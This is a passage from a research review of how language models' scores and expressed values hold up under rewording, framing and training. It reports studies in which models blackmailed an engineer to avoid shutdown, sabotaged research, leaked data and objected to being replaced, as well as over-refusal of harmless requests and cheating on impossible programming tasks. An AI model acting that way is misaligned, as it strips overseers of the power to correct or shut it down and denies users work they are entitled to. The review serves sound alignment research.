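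### What control benchmarks and fresh tests reveal

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) propose defining contamination by its effect, so that a score is contaminated if it is higher than the model's performance on a comparable test would predict. They distinguish three cases by how far the inflated performance extends, and test for them with reworded questions, new questions and a related benchmark. The table applies this approach to what a model might have learned. "Drops" means that the model's score is lower than its result on the original test would predict.

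| What training taught | Reworded test | New items of the same kind | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact wording of test questions | Drops | Drops | Drops |
| Answers to those questions in any wording | Holds | Drops | Drops |
| A method for that kind of item | Holds | Holds | Drops |
| A general skill | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Experimental evidence supports the second row. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built programming tasks in which a model must choose one of four values, and the correct choice depends on an arbitrary private list. Models trained on the relevant part of the list scored 3 to 11 points higher than models trained on a different part. The advantage was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and it remained at 3 to 6 points when he restructured them. A reworded test would therefore have missed nearly all of this leak.

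Only a related benchmark can reveal shallow generalization, but choosing one is difficult. If it is harder than the original, every model will score lower, contaminated or not. Dekoninck and colleagues deal with this by testing a group of reference models on both benchmarks and fitting a curve $H$ that converts a score on the related benchmark into the expected score on the original. The estimated inflation for a model $M$ is

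$$\delta=S_{\text{original}}(M)-H\big(S_{\text{related}}(M)\big),$$

where $S$ is the score. In their illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the related benchmark, which corresponds to 37 percent on the original. It actually scores 72 percent there, so $\delta$ is 35 points.

The correction compares a model with its peers, so inflated scores will look normal if all of the reference models have trained on similar semantic duplicates. Even a large $\delta$ needs careful interpretation, because two benchmarks in the same area never measure quite the same thing. Dekoninck and colleagues consider inflation that shows up only on a related benchmark to be by far the least severe kind.

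*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two Chinese models scored 13 and 16 points lower on 89 familiar programming tasks when the requirements or starting code changed. The drops may mean that the models had learned too much about the original tasks, but the modified tasks could also be harder, and the comparison does not correct for that.

The same study found much more direct evidence of exact duplicates. When researchers let Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base keep writing after answering a test question, it produced other questions from the same test with their answers. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval this way, in one case including a typo. The researchers counted only text that matched exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so this check could miss a model trained on paraphrases.

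Yang and colleagues recommend writing new tests and using each only once, as programming competitions do with their problems. This is a good defence against memorized answers as long as the questions really are new. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), other people soon copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and derived datasets, from which it can enter later training data. A new test made by the same method as the old one also can't detect shallow generalization. For example, new murder mysteries from MuSR's generator would be much like the unseen half of the benchmark, where the fine-tuned Olmo 3 did as well as on the half covered in its fine-tuning.

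## Whether a model's expressed values survive rewording

Researchers also test whether a model's values are stable by rewording questions that have no agreed answer. If a model recommends telling a customer about a double charge in one wording and keeping quiet in another, its answer can't come from a firm commitment to honesty. Even if the recommendation stays the same in every wording, a commitment to honesty is only one of several possible explanations.

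### Inferring values from choices

Models often make choices that conflict with the values they state, and so do doctors. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) therefore inferred values from choices rather than asking about them directly. They used 50 medical dilemmas, each with two recommendations that a doctor could reasonably make. One is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Holding the patient serves beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) but goes against autonomy and justice.

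If $p_i$ is the share of attempts in which a model chooses the first option in dilemma $i$, the researchers fit

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}.$$

Here $\Delta_{i,v}$ is positive if the first option serves value $v$ better than the second, and negative if the first serves $v$ worse. The weight $w_v$ is large if the model tends to choose options that serve $v$ at the expense of other values. A value in this sense is a pattern in the model's choices, and the weight doesn't measure what happens inside the model.

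These dilemmas have no answer key. When 25 American doctors voted on the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70 percent of the votes in 24 of them. Most models, in contrast, almost always gave the same recommendation when asked ten times. Autonomy received 44 percent of the total weight in the doctors' combined choices but 6 percent in GPT-5.2's.

These percentages depend on people's judgements about which option serves which value. When eight physicians labelled the cases again, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. So a model's choices can be very stable even if the values researchers infer from them change with the labelling.

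### Wording, framing and deployment context

A moral question can change in several ways while the events it describes stay the same. The table lists three of these changes, then one that alters the content.

| What changes | Question | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | I charged a customer twice by mistake, and she hasn't noticed. Should I tell her? | |
| Wording | A customer paid double because of my error and isn't aware of it. Ought I to let her know? | Yes |
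| Framing | A clerk charged a customer twice by mistake, and she hasn't noticed. Should the clerk tell her? | Disputed |
| Deployment context | Write a newspaper column about this clerk, and decide what it should advise. | Disputed |
| Content | I charged a customer twice by mistake, but she noticed and has her money back. Should I tell her? | Not necessarily |

Rewording a moral question shouldn't change a model's answer, because a paraphrase by definition keeps the meaning. Framing covers who tells the story and what the account emphasizes. One view is that framing shouldn't change the answer either, since what a person ought to do depends on the events. Otherwise, people who are good at presenting themselves would get better verdicts.

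The opposing view is that the choice of narrator is evidence. A sensible listener allows that people may leave out facts that make them look bad, and may judge someone who seems sorry less harshly. A third-person version removes some of these clues and can make an action seem more or less deliberate, so a model that changes its verdict may be responding to a real difference.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) defines deployment context as the high-level task a model performs while making a choice, such as writing a news article. The task can reasonably affect tone and emphasis, but whether it should affect the advice depends partly on whose view the text is meant to express.

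Researchers can measure the effects of wording and framing separately. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) varied the framing of instructions from prohibitive to permissive and tested each framing in three wordings. The effect of framing was similar across wordings, at 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 on one task and about 0.03 in all three on another.

### Rewording medical and rescue dilemmas

Chandak and colleagues tested how wording affects Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had a language model separate each case into neutral facts and phrases that express a value, such as a patient's preference for one treatment. They paraphrased the value phrases at five intensities, from changing about 20 percent of the words to changing all of them. For comparison, they reversed the phrases' meaning, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B.

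The models departed from their usual choice in 3 percent of trials with the original text, which is the retest baseline. This rate stayed below 9 percent at every intensity of paraphrase but rose to 23 percent after a reversal. This is good evidence that the wording of these phrases had little influence on the models' choices.

The 23 percent is harder to interpret, because the models usually kept their recommendation even when a statement about a value was reversed. That could be reasonable if other facts in the case mattered more, or the models may have given those statements too little weight. Doctors' responses to the reversed cases would help show which explanation is right.

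In the main experiment, the models answered in free text because the researchers thought a fixed output format might change the decision. The paraphrase test used a fixed format, so it provides less evidence about the longer answers a patient would normally get.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports a much smaller test of five frontier models on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Each model reached the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of the ten pairs, but ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

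In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar stability in models' choices to help a low-risk person or animal before an object. In one scene, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in. The model must say which it would deal with first, knowing that the other will stay in the water for another minute. With the least thinking each model allowed, nine models chose the person or animal in 7 to 79 percent of responses. Four human raters always chose the object, though this is partly because the researchers had considered reviewers' preference for the object when selecting scenes.

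The researchers then had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword the prompts, and kept the 262 rewordings that two other models accepted. Across the four models they tested, the share of responses that favoured the person or animal changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 points, and none of these changes was statistically reliable. But for Jev 1.13, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 22 points to a rise of 10, so Li and colleagues say their result doesn't establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

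The models' choices did depend on the facts of the scene. In one altered scene, a cat falls from a high balcony towards stone while a porcelain cup falls towards a padded box. In ten scenes like this, where the person or animal faced the greater danger, the models chose to help them first in 85 to 100 percent of responses.

Changes that left the question's wording alone could have a much larger effect than paraphrasing. Rewording changed how often Kimi K3 favoured the person or animal by only one point, but letting it reason for as long as possible lowered the rate from 17 to 5 percent. In four other models, inserting a sentence that gave living beings priority over property into the reasoning raised the rate by 19 to 38 points, while a reminder of the physical facts changed choices by at most about 5 points. So a model's choice can be stable across wordings and still depend on how long it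 reasons and which rule appears in its reasoning.

Refusals can be less stable than these choices. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) warns that tests using only one wording of a request can miss how much refusals weaken when someone rewords it.

### Political questionnaires in three languages

Rewording can matter more when researchers compare small differences. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on economic and social axes. They used the official English, Spanish and French versions, then reworded each by translating it into German and back.

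The table shows how much further right each model scored on the economic axis in Spanish than in English. Negative numbers mean the model scored further left in Spanish.

| Model | Official wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.56 |

Two conclusions that a researcher might draw from the official wording do not hold after rewording: that GPT-3.5 is more right-wing in Spanish, and that Qwen-2.5 has the same economic views in both languages. Other differences held up better. GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 points further right in French than in English with the official wording, and 2.6 points further right after rewording.

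The English version probably caused much of the change in the table. For four models, rewording the English statements moved the economic score 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, which makes the Spanish score look further left by comparison. The researchers collected the two sets of English answers in separate sessions, so wording may not explain all of this shift. Back-translation may also have changed what some statements mean.

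The models' broad political positions were more stable. With the official wording, all five models were economically left-wing in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 model-language combinations were on the libertarian side of the social axis. Answers to the official and reworded statements correlated at 0.92 to 0.94. One wording may therefore be enough to identify a model's broad political position, but not how that position differs between languages. A questionnaire also records agreement with statements rather than choices between actions, so it is weaker evidence of what a model would do.

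### When someone else tells the story

Changing the narrator can alter many more verdicts than small edits do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote altered versions, and four models from 2024 and 2025 made 129,156 judgments about who was at fault.

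| Change to the dilemma | Verdicts that changed (percent) |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant detail | 7.5 |
| Persuasive additions, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8 |
| First person, without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3 |
| Third person | 27.3 |

For 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, verdicts were stable under the small edits but changed with the point of view. This figure seems to count a dilemma if any of the four models changed its verdict in either rewriting. That gives each dilemma eight chances to be counted because of random variation, so the average flip rates in the table are better evidence.

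The small edits probably changed some verdicts, although the researchers regard the 7.5 percent flip rate as within the range of ordinary randomness. They reason that, on average, the models failed to give three identical verdicts on 8.3 percent of the unaltered dilemmas. But the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of three earlier ones. If one verdict in three is different for 8.3 percent of dilemmas, a single verdict differs from the majority only about 3 percent of the time. The edits also removed, altered or added details, so they weren't paraphrases in the strict sense.

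The first-person version changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, even though it keeps the narrator and replaces the forum's vocabulary, for example by ending with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual abbreviation. A change of narrator therefore can't fully explain the larger effect. Perhaps a post in the forum's style leads a model to judge as the forum's members do.

Verdicts that blamed either person alone became less common, and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one became more common. This suggests that the models were not just reasonably allowing for a one-sided account. If they had simply stopped distrusting a self-interested narrator, blame should have moved from the narrator to the other person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewritings may have subtly changed who seems responsible, how clear people's intentions are, and how close the people seem to the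 reader, so some of the new verdicts may be justified.

A model's verdict also depends on how someone asks for it. When the researchers kept the dilemmas the same but asked for an explanation before the verdict, 22.8 percent of verdicts changed. When they gave models a dilemma with no instructions, the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38 to 9 percent, and the models often offered support and practical advice instead. This drop is less certain because a language model had to infer the verdicts from free text.

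### Choosing while writing an article or a vlog script

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether deployment context affects models' choices. They had five models compare countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy, either while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no writing task. For each model and trait, they compared the choices in every pair of contexts and found significant differences in 37 percent of the 300 comparisons.

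The researchers also reworded the questions for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. Rewording produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons (10 percent), while changing the context did so in 22 of 60 (37 percent). Context clearly mattered more for this model, although these figures don't measure how large the changes were.

In a second experiment, the models chose between pairs of 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a particular region, receiving money or stopping an AI's shutdown. From these choices, the researchers estimated a utility $\mu$ for each outcome, setting the utility of "no change" to zero. The ratio $|\mu_A/\mu_B|$ is an exchange rate, the number of units of outcome B that are worth one unit of outcome A. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

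Comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates exaggerates the usual difference. The exchange rate typically differed by a factor of 1.55 between two contexts. The overall ranking of outcomes was also very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But the exceptions include choices that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

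These shifts don't necessarily mean that a model's own priorities change. A vlog script is written in the user's voice, so a model may choose what it predicts that user would say. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate changes in preference from changes in what a model infers about the user's expectations. The difference matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do when it acts for itself, though it may not matter much to someone who relies on the resulting text.

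### Stable answers and different actions

Paraphrase tests usually keep the kind of request the same. A model could pass them because one priority guides its choices in many situations, or because it has learned the expected answer to a familiar kind of moral question. In the second case, the model resembles the template learner, which recognizes a draining tank in any wording. To tell the two apart, researchers need to present the same conflict in a different kind of situation.

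Several studies find that models respond inconsistently when similar conflicts are presented in different ways. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), models facing the same conflict chose a harmful action more often when they could carry it out with a software tool than when they had to pick one of two stated options. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a "judgment-action gap", the difference between what a model judges to be right as an observer and what it does as the agent in a matched scenario. A model could score highly on reworded observer questions and still have this gap.

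*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models could send emails and read sensitive information at a fictional company. These models do well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgement but misbehaved once they had both autonomy and conflicting goals.

One extra instruction can change what a model does. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a model driving a tractor can spend extra fuel to avoid running over an animal. When the instructions mentioned that the test would also score moral conduct, one model spent the fuel to spare a pig. With neutral instructions, the same model drove on at the same point, reasoning that the pig was "just an obstacle". The extra instruction changes nothing about the pig, but it isn't a paraphrase. If the model behaved this way in every rewording of each set of instructions, its behavior would appear perfectly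 stable in a paraphrase test of either set, even though it spares the pig under only one.

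## Training values by example and by explanation

In the billing example, a company has one training case, in which a customer asks about her bill and the assistant tells her she was charged twice. The company can build on this case by rewording her question, writing new situations, or adding reasons to the reply. With reasons added, the assistant also explains that the money is hers and that she can't dispute a charge she doesn't know about.

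| What the company adds | Example | What a model might learn instead of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings | The same customer asks, "Why did I pay so much this month?" | Disclose everything whenever a customer asks about a bill |
| Situations | The extra charge belongs to another customer | A separate response for each kind of case |
| Reasons | "It's your money, so you should know." | A stock phrase to attach to replies about bills |

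As with the tank problem, paraphrases alone can't rule out a crude rule such as "disclose everything". The example with another customer's charge rules it out, but the company would need more examples for every other exception. Giving a reason for disclosure might settle such cases in advance. If the reason is that people should know what happened to their own money, it doesn't justify showing one customer another's bill. But the training loss doesn't force a model to use the reason, since the model can lower the loss just by learning to write the reason out.

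### Fifteen ways to refuse

The closest evidence on wording comes from training models to refuse dangerous requests. Such models often refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the wording of the training refusals contributes to this. They took 256 harmful requests and split each reply into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining the danger. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several versions of the replies, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. All versions used the same requests and nearly the same rationales. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered in two harmless sets and two harmful sets.

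| Training reply | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate refusal, then rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| One of 15 refusal wordings, then rationale | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |

Varying the refusal helped considerably, and the model still refused nearly all harmful requests. Dropping the refusal and keeping only the explanation helped more, but the model gave a few more harmful answers on one test. The polite opening did almost as much damage as the boilerplate refusal, although it has nothing to do with refusing. Any fixed opening apparently makes a model more likely to react to risky-sounding words.

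Another experiment supports this explanation. Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained the word "shoot". The model then answered 72 percent of harmless questions about shooting, such as those about photography, compared with 88 percent after training on rationales alone. Its answers to harmless questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. But the effect wasn't entirely specific, because the model also answered fewer harmless questions about money, 42 percent instead of 60.

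The rationale's content also matters, because a reason that could follow any request gives the model little help in telling requests apart. The model answered 80 and 72 percent of the harmless questions in the two sets when the rationale named the request, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", but 66 and 60 percent when the rationale referred only to "this kind of behavior".

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also varied the replies to harmful prompts, from one fixed refusal through ten refusals to natural replies and replies in ten styles. More varied replies led to higher safety scores in both models they tested. But natural replies contain more explanation than a fixed refusal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

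Both studies vary how the model replies but not how users ask. A brief search found no value-training experiment that varies the number of paraphrases of each request while holding the situations and the amount of text fixed. A simple experiment could train one model on 500 billing cases repeated ten times each in the same words, another on the same cases in ten different wordings, and a third on 5,000 different cases shown once each.

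### Good conduct in scenarios like the test

There is much more evidence on situations and reasons, a large part of it from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment with a fictional company's emails, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. This was a honeypot evaluation, a staged scenario in which a model can reach its goal by misconduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tried to train this behaviour away.

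The researchers think the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. When the model had to act on its own with software tools, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude, which fits this account.

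The researchers' main measure was the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22 percent. They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant resisted temptation in generated scenarios much like the test, but this lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

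For the next set of transcripts, the researchers also instructed the assistant, in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), to think carefully about its role, be transparent, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant resisted the temptation in these transcripts too, but it reasoned more about ethics. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1 percent.

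Two of the published excerpts show the difference. In the one written without the extra instructions, a ship-repair assistant compares safety with downtime at length but rejects sabotaging a rival system in a single sentence. The assistant in the other excerpt lists its ethical obligations, then plans to document the problem, state its objections and use proper channels. Because this second assistant plans more actions as well as giving more reasons, the drop from 15 to 3 percent is good evidence that better responses help, but weaker evidence that the reasons in particular do.

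More seriously, training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit, which places the model in many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained partly on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This resembles the shallow generalization found with benchmarks. A developer who trains on the test's scenarios also loses the test as a useful warning sign.

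Ten thousand scenarios can therefore have little variety if they all present the same choice. Moving the double charge from a phone company to a hospital changes many details but not the decision. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a method for generating training scenarios that is meant to avoid this. A model first plans contrasts between good and bad behaviour, then places them in particular domains, so that the decisions vary as well as the details.

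### Advice for someone else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient dataset did not resemble the test. In it, users facing ethical dilemmas ask the assistant for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences take more actions without human approval, because attacks are moving faster than staff can respond. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests automating only the actions that are easy to reverse.

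Three million tokens of such conversations reduced misconduct about as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios, which was 28 times larger. The resulting model also did best in the broader audit. The drop in misconduct is surprising because the model was trained to give advice in a chat, while the test required it to act on its own with tools. Models often judge a situation well when asked about it but behave badly when placed in it, so better advice might not have led to better conduct.

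The researchers also tested which steps in making the dataset mattered. For each dilemma, Claude drafted the user's message, revised it, and wrote a reply, instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then rewrote the reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped revising the user's message, the misconduct rate was 2 percent, within the margin of error of the full method's result. When they skipped rewriting the reply, the rate was 19 percent, close to the original 22 percent.

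Training on a good range of situations therefore achieved almost nothing when the replies were mediocre. This is the study's clearest result on what situations contribute by themselves. It doesn't show that reasons made the difference, since rewriting a reply can change its advice, tone and explanation all at once. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that the dataset works by teaching ethical reasoning. "Reasoning" here means the explanation that the user sees, because they had turned off the model's separate thinking text for these datasets.

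### Tools that nobody needs

In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. In some of these, they kept the user's request word for word but added more varied and complex system prompts and descriptions of software tools that were never useful for the request. Mixing in these conversations made the model improve faster in the honeypot evaluations.

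Kutasov and colleagues call the improvement substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results. Besides changing the format, some of the new system prompts described circumstances that would supposedly make the harmful request acceptable, which made the model's decision harder. Without a comparison that adds only the tools, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the format. The format could plausibly matter, because a model trained on harmful requests only in plain chat could learn to be cautious only there.

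### A reason and a filler sentence

A small experiment better isolates the effect of stating a reason than the Anthropic study does. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used only mathematics problems to train a 4-billion-parameter model to put its final answer in a box. They then tested whether the model also boxed its answers to other questions, such as what to buy as a gift.

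After training on the examples alone, the model boxed its final answer 10 percent of the time. When every training reply also began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate was 94.5 percent. The rate stayed about as high when the researchers stopped training the model on the boxed answers themselves, so the model apparently only needed to learn to write the sentence, which it then followed.

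But the sentence "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has no connection to boxes, raised the rate to 62.5 percent. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this. Other filler sentences raised it to between 21 and 45 percent. An experiment that compares replies with and without reasons may therefore overstate the effect of the reasons, unless it also includes replies with irrelevant text in place of the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues report no such comparison.

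Boxing answers is also a much simpler rule than honesty. It has no exceptions in this experiment, so a model that repeats the rule and obeys it is always right. An assistant that wrote "I always tell customers about billing errors" before every reply would also be consistent, but it might still reveal another customer's purchases.

De la Fuente and Conmy tested richer explanations by training one model on advice that openly considered animals' suffering and another on much the same recommendations with ordinary practical reasons. The first model's responses to new prompts expressed more concern for animals. This is a weak test of values, because the score measures expressed concern, which was already in the training text. Spelling out reasons also strengthened an unwanted trait. A model trained on explicit arguments for its own continued operation produced the strongest objections to being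 shut down or replaced in new scenarios.

### Documents about a constitution

A developer can also explain values without showing the model any conversations. Kutasov and colleagues did this through midtraining, in which they trained Claude's base model on documents that discuss or illustrate the constitution. Claude wrote these documents in about a hundred types, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, each with several subtypes. Other documents were stories about AIs that behave well, which narrate what the characters think and why they act as they do. The documents present the same principles in many genres, much like the auxiliary views that helped models learn facts from court opinions and medical reports.

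After midtraining and some ordinary fine-tuning, the best mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate was much higher than the 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 because these models had received little safety training and the test covered only blackmail. The stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Larger collections of documents worked better, up to the largest the researchers tried, about 350 million tokens.

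To test whether the format mattered, the researchers turned documents into chats in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with lightly rephrased information from the document. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas the chats may teach the assistant to make things up when asked about itself.

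A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. As evidence against this, Kutasov and colleagues report that models that recalled the constitution's facts better also answered open-ended questions better and blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, which weakens this evidence because more text could improve recall and reduce blackmail separately. The fall in blackmail is more convincing, since the constitution doesn't directly discuss such scenarios and reciting it would not stop a model from sending a threatening email.

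However, the models had not fully adopted the constitution. They answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which would mean the same thing to a model that fully identified with Claude. The difference remained when the fine-tuning data included good examples of answers about values, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed it too. Some of what the models learned may have been knowledge about a character named Claude, which they don't always apply to themselves.

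### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Explanations can also determine which value a model learns from the same examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the examples were chats where an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The assistant could prefer them because it likes affordable things, because it likes American things, or just because of its taste in cheese. Paraphrases of the chats would be consistent with all three reasons.

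The researchers wrote two specifications, which describe how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by support for America. They midtrained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each, then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese chats. The first copy went on to prefer more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats contributed something even though they were only about cheese.

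Li and colleagues then applied the method to honeypot evaluations in which an email assistant learns that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were short conversations without tools. The table shows misconduct rates in percent.

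| Model | Before training | Conversations with reasoning | Documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

With midtraining, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same level, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. This comparison excludes the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents. On Qwen3-32B, training on enough conversations with reasoning worked as well as the combined method, and both left almost no misconduct. Apparently, reasons in the replies can largely substitute for reasons in documents if there are enough of them.

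The study also compares reasons with additional rules, which is close to comparing reasons with additional situations. Its three specifications contained the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added the values behind each rule, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the version with values. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

Adding subrules and adding explanations both reduced misconduct. The two differed more in how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time after training on the bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that explanations help models interpret rules as intended. A subrule may still be the safer guide in a case it covers exactly, such as another customer's bill.

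Because the team released its models, de la Fuente and Conmy could test two of the Qwen3-32B versions. The version with midtraining misbehaved in 4 percent of attempts on average, compared with 12 percent for the version trained on conversations alone. Data leaks fell from 20 percent to zero, which accounted for the whole improvement. The rate of endangering an employee rose from about 5 to 9 percent, so an average can hide that a model applies a value in one kind of situation and not another.

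Both versions had also lost ability. Qwen3-32B answered 70 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly before this training, while the version trained on conversations alone answered 46 percent and the midtrained version 57 percent. De la Fuente and Conmy attribute much of the loss to training on text written by another model, Claude. When they trained Qwen on Claude's conversations mixed with Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests, it scored 69 percent and misbehaved only 4 percent of the time. Developers who have one model write explanations or paraphrases for another should check for the same loss of ability.

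### Rewarding good behaviour in one field

Values can also spread when the training data contain no example answers to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI created difficult conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. The researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that met the criteria.

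The model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and benefit than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, with an average gain of 9 points. Thirty gains and three declines were statistically significant. Some of the evaluations required models to use tools, although the new training data had no examples of tool use.

A narrower version used only conversations about health, and the resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. On a test of whether models avoid cheating when a programming task is impossible, its score rose from 14 to 40 out of 100. So a value can spread without examples from many fields. The researchers don't compare the health-only model with the broader one on the same full set of tests, so it is unclear how much the additional fields contribute.

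To test whether the conversations alone were enough, the team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. This matches the result for unrewritten advice in the Anthropic study. In both cases, the model was trained on the same difficult situations but learned little about values, because the training signal for its responses didn't reflect those values well enough.

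The OpenAI model also became more cautious, refusing 24 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13, and 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, since the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only requests that both models answered. The average gain was 3.6 points on evaluations based on real users' conversations, so some of the larger gains elsewhere may depend on the artificial style of the tests.

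Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models in these two studies, partly with evaluations that outsiders can't run. Both companies had good reason to find out what works, but also an interest in reporting success. The midtraining study also involved Anthropic researchers, but it used open models that others could check. The boxing experiment is independent and supports the idea that stating a rule helps a behaviour spread, but only for small models and simple traits.

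None of these studies lets a developer predict from a value's description what else training on it will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each affected a model's choices on 66. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one affected the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activations as they processed responses for and against each value predicted the effects better, with a correlation of 0.45, where the highest possible was about 0.89. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

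## How firmly trained-in values hold

A company can ask its assistant whether customers should learn about billing errors, and can watch what the assistant does when it finds a double charge. Even if the assistant does well on both tests, it may not stay honest after further training or when honesty has a downside. To find out, researchers have to train the model on something else or give it a reason not to follow the value, and then test it again.

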